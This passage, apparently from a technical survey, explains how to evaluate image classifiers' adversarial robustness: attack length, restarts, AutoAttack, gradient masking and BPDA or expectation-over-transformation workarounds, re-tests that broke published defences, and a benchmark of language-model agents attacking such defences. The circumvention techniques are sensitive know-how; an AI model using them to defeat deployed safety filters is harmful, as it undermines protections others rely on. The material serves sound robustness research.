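The best-known case of too short a search is in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow used adversarial training (training on attacked images) on an ImageNet classifier, and added a penalty for any difference between the logits (the network's raw scores) of an image and those of its attacked version. They reported a robust accuracy of 27.9% against white-box targeted attacks with budgets of up to 16/255, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without the penalty.

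The attacks used at most ten steps of at most 2 levels each. That is enough to move a colour value from the original picture to either edge of the allowed range, but crossing the full range of 32 levels takes at least 16 steps. With a uniformly random start, three in eight colour values begin too far from a given edge to reach it in ten steps.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the team's released ImageNet network. The released test code ran 20 steps by default, and raising this to 100 already lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. With perturbations of up to 16/255, the targeted attack produced the chosen wrong class on 98.6% of the pictures, and the network classified 0.6% correctly. Under an untargeted attack, accuracy was 0.1%. The attack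 needed more steps on this network than on an undefended one but eventually succeeded about as often.

Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released network but said their 27.9% came from other, unreleased models. The re-test therefore doesn't strictly refute the published figure, which nobody outside the team could check.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues varied the step size, number of steps and number of restarts on several networks in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), using 1,000 test images per dataset. The table gives robust accuracy for some of these networks. MNIST is the standard collection of handwritten digits, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. Logit squeezing is a method related to logit pairing that penalises large logits and needs less computation.

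| Network | Default attack | More and longer steps | The same, with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training and logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, released logit-pairing network | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

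On MNIST, with a budget of 76.5 levels, the default attack took 40 steps of 2.55 levels. The stronger attack took 200 steps of 50 levels, then repeated them from 10,000 starting points. On Tiny ImageNet, the default attack took 10 steps of 2 levels. The stronger attack took 400 steps of 4 levels, then added 100 restarts. The second column changes both the number of steps and their length, so readers can't tell from the table which had more effect.

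A weak attack can also rank networks in the wrong order. Under the default test, the released Tiny ImageNet network has higher accuracy than the one with adversarial training alone, 31.8% to 25.5%. Under the thorough test, it has lower accuracy, 3.6% to 16.3%. Not every form of logit pairing failed, however. On CIFAR-10, a network with logit pairing kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for the best network with adversarial training alone. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether this gain was real or whether adversarial examples were only harder to find.

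### What a plateau proves

To find out whether a search was long enough, an evaluator can plot robust accuracy against the number of steps. If the curve is still falling at the last step, the reported accuracy is too high. Carlini recommends continuing until the curve flattens, with 1,000 steps as a safe starting point, because no realistic attacker can compute 100 steps but not 1,000. The number needed grows with the budget and shrinks with the step size. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with steps of one level, he had always seen attacks converge within 1,000. (He later marked this advice as out of date and pointed readers to the longer *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.)

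A flat curve shows only that this attack has stopped improving, and a different attack may still do better. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran a version of PGD for 1,000 steps on robust networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, using seven step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The runs tended to level off at every step size. With the same number of steps, an attack that adapts its step size reached a higher loss and almost always a lower robust accuracy.

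In the extreme case, the gradient is zero and the image never changes, so the curve is flat from the first step. Some published checks are therefore weaker than they look. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports only a marginal drop between 100 and 1,000 steps and hardly any change with restarts, and takes the stability under restarts as a sign that the gradients are not misleading the attack. But an attack with useless gradients would produce the same pattern. The next section covers tests that can tell these two cases apart.

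### Restarts and the worst case per image

PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, so two runs on the same image can end differently. An evaluator who uses restarts should count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly after every run. Suppose a network correctly classifies ten unmodified images, then one run fools it on images 1 to 4 and another on images 3 to 6. Each run alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, as does their average, but the two runs together fooled the network on six images, so its measured robust accuracy is 40%.

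Restarts help most when successful starting points are rare. If one run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling the network on some image, the probability that at least one of 100 independent runs will succeed is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. With 10,000 runs, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Mosbach and colleagues found images like this for an MNIST network trained with a variant of logit pairing, where only a few starting points led to a high loss. Their full search could take 10,000 runs of 200 steps each, or 2 million steps, for one image.

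Earlier evidence had suggested that restarts make little difference. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much better solutions than PGD, though they granted that isolated ones might exist. The two findings are compatible because they concern different networks. Restarts lowered accuracy under attack by 34 points on the logit-squeezing network and by less than 5 on the adversarially trained one. An evaluator can't know in advance which kind of network is under test, so Carlini's suggestion of at least ten random starts is a precaution worth the small effort.

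Repeated runs can understate robustness if the classifier behaves randomly. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* describes a classifier that may reject an input, and notes that, given enough tries, it would probably reject even an unaltered picture at least once. A worst-case measure over many runs would count that rejection as a successful attack, so the paper estimates the probability of a correct answer instead.

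### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, the suite behind the RobustBench leaderboard, so that evaluators would not have to choose step sizes and restarts for each network. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

The computation an attack requires is easiest to express in passes. A forward pass runs the network on an image, and a backward pass calculates the gradient. The last column below gives the number of steps multiplied by the passes per step.

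| Attack | How it searches | Runs and length | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | Raises the loss with adaptive steps | 1 run of 100 steps | 200 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | The same with another loss, towards 9 wrong classes | 9 runs of 100 steps | 1,800 |
| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest change that reaches each of 9 wrong classes | 9 runs of 100 steps | 2,700 |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and uses only the network's scores | 1 run of 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

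An image that resists everything therefore costs about 9,700 passes.

APGD, or Auto-PGD, adjusts its own step size. It starts at 2ε (16/255 when ε is 8/255), which is long enough to cross the whole allowed range in one step. It then checks its progress at set points, which in a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change then. After each halving it returns to the best image found so far, so the search moves from wide exploration to small refinements near its best result.

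The second change concerns the loss. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks towards zero as p(y) approaches 1, and a designer can cause this without changing the label the classifier gives any image, by multiplying all the logits by a large constant. If the logits for three classes are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct, p(y) is 0.87 and the gradient is usable. Multiplying these logits by 100 makes 1 − p(y) about 10^−87, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

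The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss avoids this by dividing one difference of logits by another:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

In the example, the loss equals −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. After the rescaling, it is −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100), which is also −0.5. Adding a constant to all logits also leaves it unchanged. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and becomes positive when a wrong class has the largest logit. The targeted version replaces the largest other logit with the logit of the chosen class and, in the denominator, the third-largest logit with the average of the third and fourth. A filter that only blocks or allows has two logits, so an evaluator can't apply either formula to it unchanged.

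Croce and Hein compared two attack losses on a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Its accuracy was 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy, which made it look almost perfectly robust, but 41.16% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss. Across 43 networks, the choice of loss mattered more than the step rule. Average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy. Adaptive steps lowered it to 54.00%, and also switching to the untargeted DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%.

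The other two attacks guard against failures of the APGD attacks. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced FAB, a minimum-norm attack. Square Attack uses no gradients, so misleading gradients can't stall it. On one CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 79.28%, FAB did not lower accuracy at all. The two APGD attacks reduced it to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. Together, the four attacks reduced it to 18.50%, lower than any one did alone, because they succeeded on partly different images.

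Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published networks and found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. Adversarial training held up much better. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, so their conjecture about PGD was roughly right for their own network. The one network for which AutoAttack did not find a lower accuracy came from Qin and colleagues, who had reported 52.81% after 180 restarts of 200 steps each. AutoAttack got 52.84% with a fraction of the computation. Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it finds every adversarial example.

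### Counting passes instead of steps

Step counts are hard to compare across attacks. Each step of APGD takes one forward and one backward pass, while each step of FAB takes two forward and one backward. The untargeted version of FAB needs gradients for every class at each step, which is why AutoAttack uses the targeted version. Square Attack uses no backward passes. Some attacks also restart or tune settings internally, and a step count may not include that work.

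In *AttackBench*, a 2025 conference paper, Cinà, Rony and colleagues counted every forward and backward pass through the network. They stopped each attack after 2,000 passes per image, equivalent to 1,000 ordinary PGD steps, and kept the best altered image found by then. Many attack programs instead return the last image, which may be worse. The team ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks with their default settings, taking the code from six software libraries and from the attacks' inventors. The targets were five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, but the ImageNet tests left out some implementations that had done poorly on CIFAR-10.

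The benchmark scores attacks over the whole robustness curve. For each image, the team took the smallest successful change that any attack had found, which gives the curve of an imaginary best attack. With A for clean accuracy and ε_0 for the budget at which this best curve reaches zero,

optimality = (A·ε_0 − area under the attack's curve) / (A·ε_0 − area under the best curve)

For the five images from the previous section, with smallest known changes of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 14 levels, A is 0.8, ε_0 is 14, and the area under the best curve is 6.4. An attack that finds changes of 0, 4, 6, 12 and 14 levels has an area of 7.2 and scores (0.8 × 14 − 7.2)/(0.8 × 14 − 6.4), or 83%. The final score averages this percentage over all networks in a dataset.

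The table shows the top attack for each norm, with forward and backward passes added together.

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Score | Passes | Best on ImageNet | Score | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | 1,998 | σ-zero | 99.8% | 1,998 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | 1,990 | APGD | 98.0% | 1,366 |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 92.9% | 1,996 | DDN | 98.6% | 2,000 |
| ℓ∞ | APGD, targeted | 97.6% | 1,213 | APGD, targeted | 99.2% | 1,416 |

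σ-zero, PDPGD and DDN are gradient attacks that, like APGD, adapt as they go, and none of the attacks at the top uses a fixed step size. Plain PGD still scored 93.2% in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, so a fixed step is a moderate handicap there. The fast gradient sign method, which the benchmark ran at a series of budgets, scored 62.9%. No attack reached 100% in any norm, which supports AutoAttack's practice of combining several.

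A pass is a fairer unit than a step but does not measure computing time. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, the AdvLib library's PGD and the Foolbox library's basic iterative method (PGD without the random start) each used about 1,990 passes, but the first took 282 seconds and the second took 692. Passes on the same network can also require different amounts of computation. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) observed in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* that the values inside a network soon change very little between steps, so their attack saves part of the forward pass by reusing old values where the change is small.

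### The same attack in different libraries

The attack in the previous section that scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another was APGD in ℓ1 on CIFAR-10. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to one default setting, the number of random starting points. The inventors' code uses one, and the ART library's version uses five. APGD works at a fixed budget ε, so the benchmark has to run it at a series of values to find the smallest that works, all within a total of 2,000 passes. Five starts at each ε used up the passes before the search reached the small budgets. The low score therefore depends partly on the benchmark's rules. Someone testing at one fixed ε with plenty of computing time would have good reason to prefer five starts.

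Another gap has more to do with the loss. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, APGD scored 97% in AdvLib, which uses the DLR loss by default, but 39.1% in its inventors' code, which used cross-entropy. The way gradients are computed can also matter. Some implementations of FAB and the Carlini and Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them. One backward pass on the difference would give the same result, so these implementations use an extra pass at every step and complete fewer steps within the same limit on passes.

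APGD's scores also differed in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, from about 97.5% in the inventors' code to 77.5% in ART. The team also found programming errors. One library's version of the DeepFool attack stopped with an error for certain labels, and the original code of another attack crashed unless its starting points had already fooled the network on every image. Weak defaults are harder to notice than crashes because they produce a robust accuracy that is too high but looks ordinary.

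## When an attack fails although the classifier is weak

More steps and restarts help an attack only if the gradient points in a useful direction. In gradient masking, a network has adversarial examples within the perturbation budget, but the attack doesn't find them because the network's gradients are zero, random or misleading.

Suppose a classifier rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before it processes the image. Values of 117, 118 and 119 all become 128, so the gradient at 118 is zero and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. Yet lowering the value by 7 levels, to 111, changes the rounded value to 96. An attacker with a budget of 8 levels could therefore shift the network's input at this pixel by 32 levels, a change that PGD misses.

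### Causes and remedies

Rounding is a non-differentiable step, meaning one without a usable slope, and so is JPEG compression. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner get past such steps with a stand-in. The attack keeps the real step when it computes the classifier's answer, but replaces it with a similar smooth function when it computes the gradient. If the step g changes the image only slightly, the stand-in can simply be "no change", which gives

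gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, computed at the point g(x)

The method is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. In the rounding example, the attack would treat the slope as 1 and start to move the pixel. The direction is only roughly right, so the attack often needs more steps. The attack works far worse if it also uses the stand-in to compute the classifier's answer.

Randomness causes a different problem. One ImageNet defence resizes each picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and places it at random in a frame of 331 pixels, which allows 12,528 combinations. A gradient computed for one combination can be wrong for the next. The remedy, expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over n random draws r_1 to r_n at every step:

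average gradient ≈ (1/n) × [∇L(f_r1(x)) + … + ∇L(f_rn(x))]

Even with many more patterns, the attack needs only a modest sample of the combinations at each step to find changes that work for most of them. The defence's designers had called an attack on that scale "computationally impossible".

Saturated outputs make the gradient vanish, as the rescaled logits in the previous section did. Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains a network whose softmax values are so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient rounds to zero. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues re-tested it on 100 images. Accuracy was 95% under the original attack and 99% under APGD with cross-entropy. It fell to 1% when they computed the loss from the raw logits, and to 0% under APGD with the DLR loss. But the DLR loss was less effective than cross-entropy against a detector called Deep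 Neural Rejection, leaving 20% accuracy rather than 2%, because the detector's scores were nearly equal and DLR divides by a difference between scores.

Long computations can also make the gradient too small or too large to be useful, because it is a product of many factors. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to almost 14,000. PixelDefend, for example, uses an image generator to "purify" each picture before classifying it. The PixelDefend paper dismissed an attack through the whole process because of this problem and the amount of computation required. An attacker can instead use BPDA and treat the purifier as if it returned its input when computing the gradient. The attacker can also search only among images that the purifier would leave unchanged.

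### Seven of nine defences in 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. They kept each paper's own threat model and used the full test sets for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1,000 random images for ImageNet. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. The table covers the cases for which they give an earlier accuracy for comparison.

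| Defence | Main cause of masking | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Non-differentiable step | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | Non-differentiable step | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations (ImageNet) | Non-differentiable and random steps | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing (ImageNet) | Randomness | 32.8% | 0.0% |
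| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Long computation | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A network that combined this encoding with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy under attack, compared with 47% for Mądry and colleagues' network, which used adversarial training alone. The thermometer network's designers had trained it on images from a weak attack, so it never learned to resist a stronger one.

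The team broke six defences completely and a seventh, Defense-GAN, only partially, leaving it with 55% accuracy on MNIST. One of the six was a method for detecting adversarial examples, and its inventors told the team that they had not intended it as a defence. The re-test did not lower the robustness claimed in the two remaining papers, both of which used forms of adversarial training. The team tested papers from only one year of one conference, but it tested all that met the criteria, so it cannot have picked only easy targets.

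### Thirteen defences that had tried

A natural response is to require an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team chose thirteen defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported every one they chose. Almost all had come with an adaptive attack, but the team circumvented all thirteen, and most were no more robust than a baseline model. The team contacted the designers of every defence, and all acknowledged that the attacks worked except for one group that didn't reply.

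"Circumvented" here means that accuracy fell substantially below what the paper claimed, not necessarily to zero. RobustBench still lists a network from one of the thirteen papers at 43.48% robust accuracy.

Many of the original tests reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others used an attack that was too complicated. Tramèr and colleagues found simpler attacks for every defence, usually plain gradient descent on a better loss. In five of the thirteen cases, their analysis concerned losses that don't track whether the attack succeeds. Suppose an attack adds a score for fooling the classifier to a score for escaping a detector. An image can reach a high total by doing very well on one part and failing the other, so even a perfect search may end with an image that fails as an attack. Averaging or smoothing wouldn't help in that case, because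 gradient masking isn't the problem.

For defences that detect adversarial examples, the team often replaced the loss. They took a genuine image of another class and altered the original image until an inner layer of the network represented the two similarly. A detector that relies on that representation then has little basis for telling them apart.

The team concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. Careful use of known techniques was enough, however. In May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still described a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break newly proposed defences. It lists adversarial training as a defence that holds up against such attacks, despite its other limitations.

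### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

The re-test of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence from 2024, is one example. The defence feeds a network several noisy copies of the picture at different resolutions and collects predictions from several of the network's layers. A rule called CrossMax then rescales these predictions and takes the third-highest score across the layers for each class. The defence needs no adversarial training, and its designers had tested it with AutoAttack.

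Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense using its designers' code and attacked 100 test images ten times with a perturbation size of 8/255. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. From the fourth row onwards, each attack adds a change to the one above it.

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
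|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Images made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, another loss and further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax with a plain average while making the altered images helped the attack most on CIFAR-10. Those images also fooled the complete defence, so CrossMax had made errors harder to find more than it had prevented them. The figures are rough because only 100 images were tested, but sampling error cannot explain a drop of 50 points. The defence's designers also report somewhat higher accuracy for larger models and for a version with adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues could not test those because neither the models nor their training code was public.

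Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found a bug in the first version of this re-test. The attack ran in several stages and measured the budget from the previous stage's output, so some changes were ten times larger than allowed. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound only if every altered image is within the budget, so the first version's result was not a valid bound. The team now recommends saving the altered images to disk and checking them with a separate program that only runs the original defence. Even with a correct budget, some successes may be debatable. The 2025 note on implementation errors, which gave the example of a house that became a road, defends this same design.

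### Corrections on the leaderboard

In the main CIFAR-10 table of RobustBench, 16 of the 99 rows list a best known accuracy lower than the accuracy under AutoAttack. Twelve of these gaps are under 0.4 points, which a slightly more thorough search can explain. The other four are 2 to 11 points. The table below shows those four rows and a similar one from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, along with the score of the network each defence was built on, where the leaderboard names one.

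| Defence | Underlying network | AutoAttack | Best known | What exposed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, row 2 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse, row 7 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% | APGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% | APGD with BPDA |
| Neural ODE, row 16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% | APGD images made on the underlying network |
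| k-Winners-Take-All, row 94 | none named | 18.50% | 7.40% | APGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack |

MeanSparse modifies a finished network by adding an operation that suppresses part of its internal signals. The neural ODE defence adds a block that solves a differential equation. In all four rows with an underlying network, the addition appears to make the network more robust according to AutoAttack's figure, but the corrected figure is lower than the underlying network's. On this evidence, none of the four additions improved robustness, although the neural ODE network has 1.5 points more clean accuracy than the network it builds on.

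k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its designers intended this to deprive attackers of useful gradients, since a tiny change to the picture can alter which values survive. Even 7.40% may be too high. RobustBench's note on the row mentions an adaptive test that left 0.16% on a different network with the same defence.

RobustBench has a column that marks evaluations as potentially unreliable. According to Pintor and colleagues, it marks an evaluation when Square Attack, which uses no gradients, finds a lower accuracy than the gradient attacks. k-Winners-Take-All met that condition in Croce and Hein's test. The MeanSparse rows are not marked, although AutoAttack overstated their accuracy by up to 3 points, so a missing mark does not establish that an evaluation is reliable.

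### Warning signs

When accuracy levels off after many attack steps, the network may be robust or the gradient may be useless. An evaluator can test the attack by removing the limit on perturbation size. No classifier is robust without that limit, so if accuracy doesn't fall to zero, the search is failing. But an attack can pass this test and still fail at the budget being evaluated. Unlimited attacks on Ensemble Everything Everywhere succeeded, even drawing recognisable cat features on a blank image, but at 8/255 the loss had many small peaks and dips that trapped the search.

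Raising ε should also increase the attack's success, because the larger budget includes every change that the smaller one allowed. Athalye and colleagues therefore treat accuracy that stays flat as ε grows as a sign of masking. Falling accuracy is weaker evidence that the evaluation is sound, since a poor attack can improve with ε and still miss most adversarial examples at each value.

Comparing attacks can reveal two further signs of failure. Something is wrong with a white-box attack if a black-box attack does better, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Something is also wrong with a many-step attack if a single-step attack does better, since more steps should do at least as well. In the original paper on thermometer encoding, the white-box attack left 80% accuracy, but adversarial images made on another network left only 67%. Even when the stronger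 attack does better, both may have failed. Black-box attacks need many queries to find an adversarial example, and k-Winners-Take-All lost its last 11 points of accuracy only after much more searching.

Athalye and colleagues also suggest trying 100,000 or more random changes within the budget. If one of them fools the classifier where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack is at fault. Finding none is little evidence that the classifier is robust, because random noise rarely fools even an undefended network.

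Zhang and colleagues tested the attack directly. They retrained the classifier's last layer so that every test image had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack on this altered classifier. Since an adversarial example always exists in this test, any miss is a failure of the attack. For Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the original attack succeeded in only 60% of cases. A perfect score would be evidence that the attack works, but not proof, because the planted examples may be easier to find than real ones.

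Gradients that look meaningful to people are a poor substitute for these tests. Many robust networks have them, and Ensemble Everything Everywhere presented them as evidence of robustness. The re-test found very little robustness in the defence, even though it had such gradients. The same was true of ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences from 2020.

### Indicators inside the attack

The signs above require extra attacks. Pintor and colleagues instead monitor the attack while it runs, and link each symptom to a remedy.

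| Indicator | When it fires | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, within a distance of 0.001 | Average over random samples |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that is not one | Return the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps brought at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More or longer steps |
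| Transfer failure | The image fools the substitute model but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails without a budget | Change the loss |

Silent success is a programming fault that evaluators can fix automatically. The team found it in the PGD code of the four most used attack libraries. The last two remedies still require someone to study the defence and design a new attack.

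The team tried the indicators on seven defences, using 100 images for each. Every original evaluation triggered at least one indicator. After the fixes, accuracy under attack fell from 67% to 9% for k-Winners-Take-All, from 48% to 0% for Ensemble Diversity, and from 77% to 1% for one detector from a larger defence. All three come from the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined. Breaking Ensemble Diversity only required increasing the attack from the original ten steps to 100.

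As a control, the team ran the indicators on an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. None fired, and accuracy under attack was 0% and 48% respectively. Two networks are too few to estimate how often the indicators raise a false alarm. The team also knew beforehand that most of the seven evaluations were flawed, so the experiment shows that the indicators recognise known faults, but not how they would handle new ones. Pintor and colleagues compare the indicators to software tests, which can all pass without proving a program free of bugs. Some indicators also still fired after the team's own fixes. On k-Winners-Take-All, two were still firing when accuracy had fallen to 9%, which hints that a better attack would lower it further.

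### Automated screening in Auto-ART

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, April 2026) presents a program that screens a classifier for gradient masking before running expensive attacks. The program measures the average length of the loss gradient, the gap between white-box and black-box results, and the gradient's sensitivity to noise. It flags the classifier if at least two of the three exceed their thresholds. The paper reports a detection rate of 92%.

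That rate is 11 of 12 set-ups known to have masked gradients. The paper doesn't name the set-ups, and Talluri chose the threshold for the gradient signal so that the rate on these same 12 would be at least 92%. It therefore shows how well the threshold fits these cases, and the rate on new ones could be much lower.

The gradient signal also misses zero gradients by design, because it gives a warning only when the gradient's length is above 0.1. Saturated outputs and rounding make the gradient zero, which is the condition that Pintor and colleagues' first indicator detects. A classifier with zero gradients would get the best possible score on this check, and only the other two signals could flag it.

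Talluri also screened ten networks from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table. The gradient signal flagged two, with robust accuracies of 60.27% and 43.21%, and Talluri treats the flags as correct partly because these accuracies are low. But masking makes accuracy look too high, so low accuracy is not evidence of it. RobustBench lists no lower best known accuracy for either network, so the flags may be false alarms. The ten did not include any of the four networks with large corrections, which would have been the obvious test. At least two rows in the paper's list of networks also combine figures from different RobustBench entries.

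Auto-ART's second screening tool compares the distance between classes in the network's internal representation with the spread within each class. Its ranking of the ten networks agreed well with AutoAttack's (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), so it may be a quick way to sort many candidates. This comparison can't show whether the tool detects masking that also defeats AutoAttack. For now, Auto-ART is better used to select networks for closer examination than to clear them.

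### Language models as evaluators

A language model might do some of the work of studying each defence for an adaptive attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025). They gave agents (language models that can run code and read the results) the code of a defence, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images to alter. They counted a defence as broken if the agent pushed its accuracy below half of its clean accuracy.

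The team started from 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 that described distinct defences with public code. They got the code running for only 46 of these, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a teaching course, rewritten to be short and easy to analyse.

The best agent on the research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of 51 defences (21%). On the teaching code, the best agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and broke 18 of 24 (75%), while Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13. The paper gives both 13% and 17% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the research code.

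Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four stages, which show where the 3.7 agent got stuck. It got 31 of the 51 research defences to run on an image in the required form, and obtained a gradient for 22. A single-step attack worked on 13 and a multi-step attack on 11. The agent failed most often at the first stage, where it lost 20 defences before it could test their robustness, often because the code was complicated or outdated. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library. Masking mattered in the later stages. In one case, the agent replaced a blocked step with a made-up gradient unrelated to the classifier, which gave the attack a useless direction.

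Even a perfect attacker might not reach 100% under this rule, which counts a defence as broken only if its accuracy under attack falls to half its clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and an accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack, just above that threshold. The benchmark includes at least one defence based on adversarial training, which could survive because it is partly robust. The benchmark team also warns that breaking its implementation of a defence does not prove that the published version is broken, since some implementations were simplified or used poor settings.

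The scores are now dated because they come from models available by early 2025, and agents had gone from 4% to 55% on a software engineering benchmark in under a year, according to the paper. Cost was already no obstacle, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

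## The classifier's confidence score and the operating threshold

In the robust accuracies above, an image counts as misclassified whenever a wrong class has the highest score, however narrow its lead. But a deployed filter often acts only when a score passes a threshold that the operator sets, so whether an altered image evades the filter depends on that threshold as well as on the network.

### Scores and scale

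A classifier's confidence score is its largest softmax value. The softmax value of a class with logit z is exp(z) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the classes' logits. The table starts from the logits 2, 1 and 0 and multiplies all three by a constant.

| Multiplier | Logits | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
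| 3 | 6, 3, 0 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 20, 10, 0 | 99.995% | 0.005% | under 0.001% |

Class 1 has the highest score in every row. Four networks that differed only in this multiplier would give the same answer to every picture and have the same adversarial examples, but one would report a confidence of 51% and another almost 100%. A score of 90% is a probability only if about 90% of the answers with that score are right, which someone has to check on labelled pictures.

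Defensive distillation, the early defence with saturated outputs, scales logits in this way. Training divides the logits by a constant, usually 100, so the network learns much larger ones, and the finished network runs without the division. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to an average of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on the distilled one.

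### The panda and the gibbon

The best-known example comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one step of the fast gradient sign method, which changes each colour value by about 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, the classifier labels the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

A wrong answer can have a much higher score than the right answer it replaced, as the example shows. A system that ignored every answer scored below 90% would have discarded the correct label and accepted the false one, so low confidence is not a reliable sign of tampering.

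The picture is a single case, in which the correct class started with only 57.7%, so it does not show how often this happens. It also does not show that "gibbon" was 99.3% likely by any standard outside the network. Halving all of GoogLeNet's logits would leave both labels unchanged but lower the gibbon score to at most 92%, and to 27% if the remaining 0.7% had been spread evenly over the other 999 classes.

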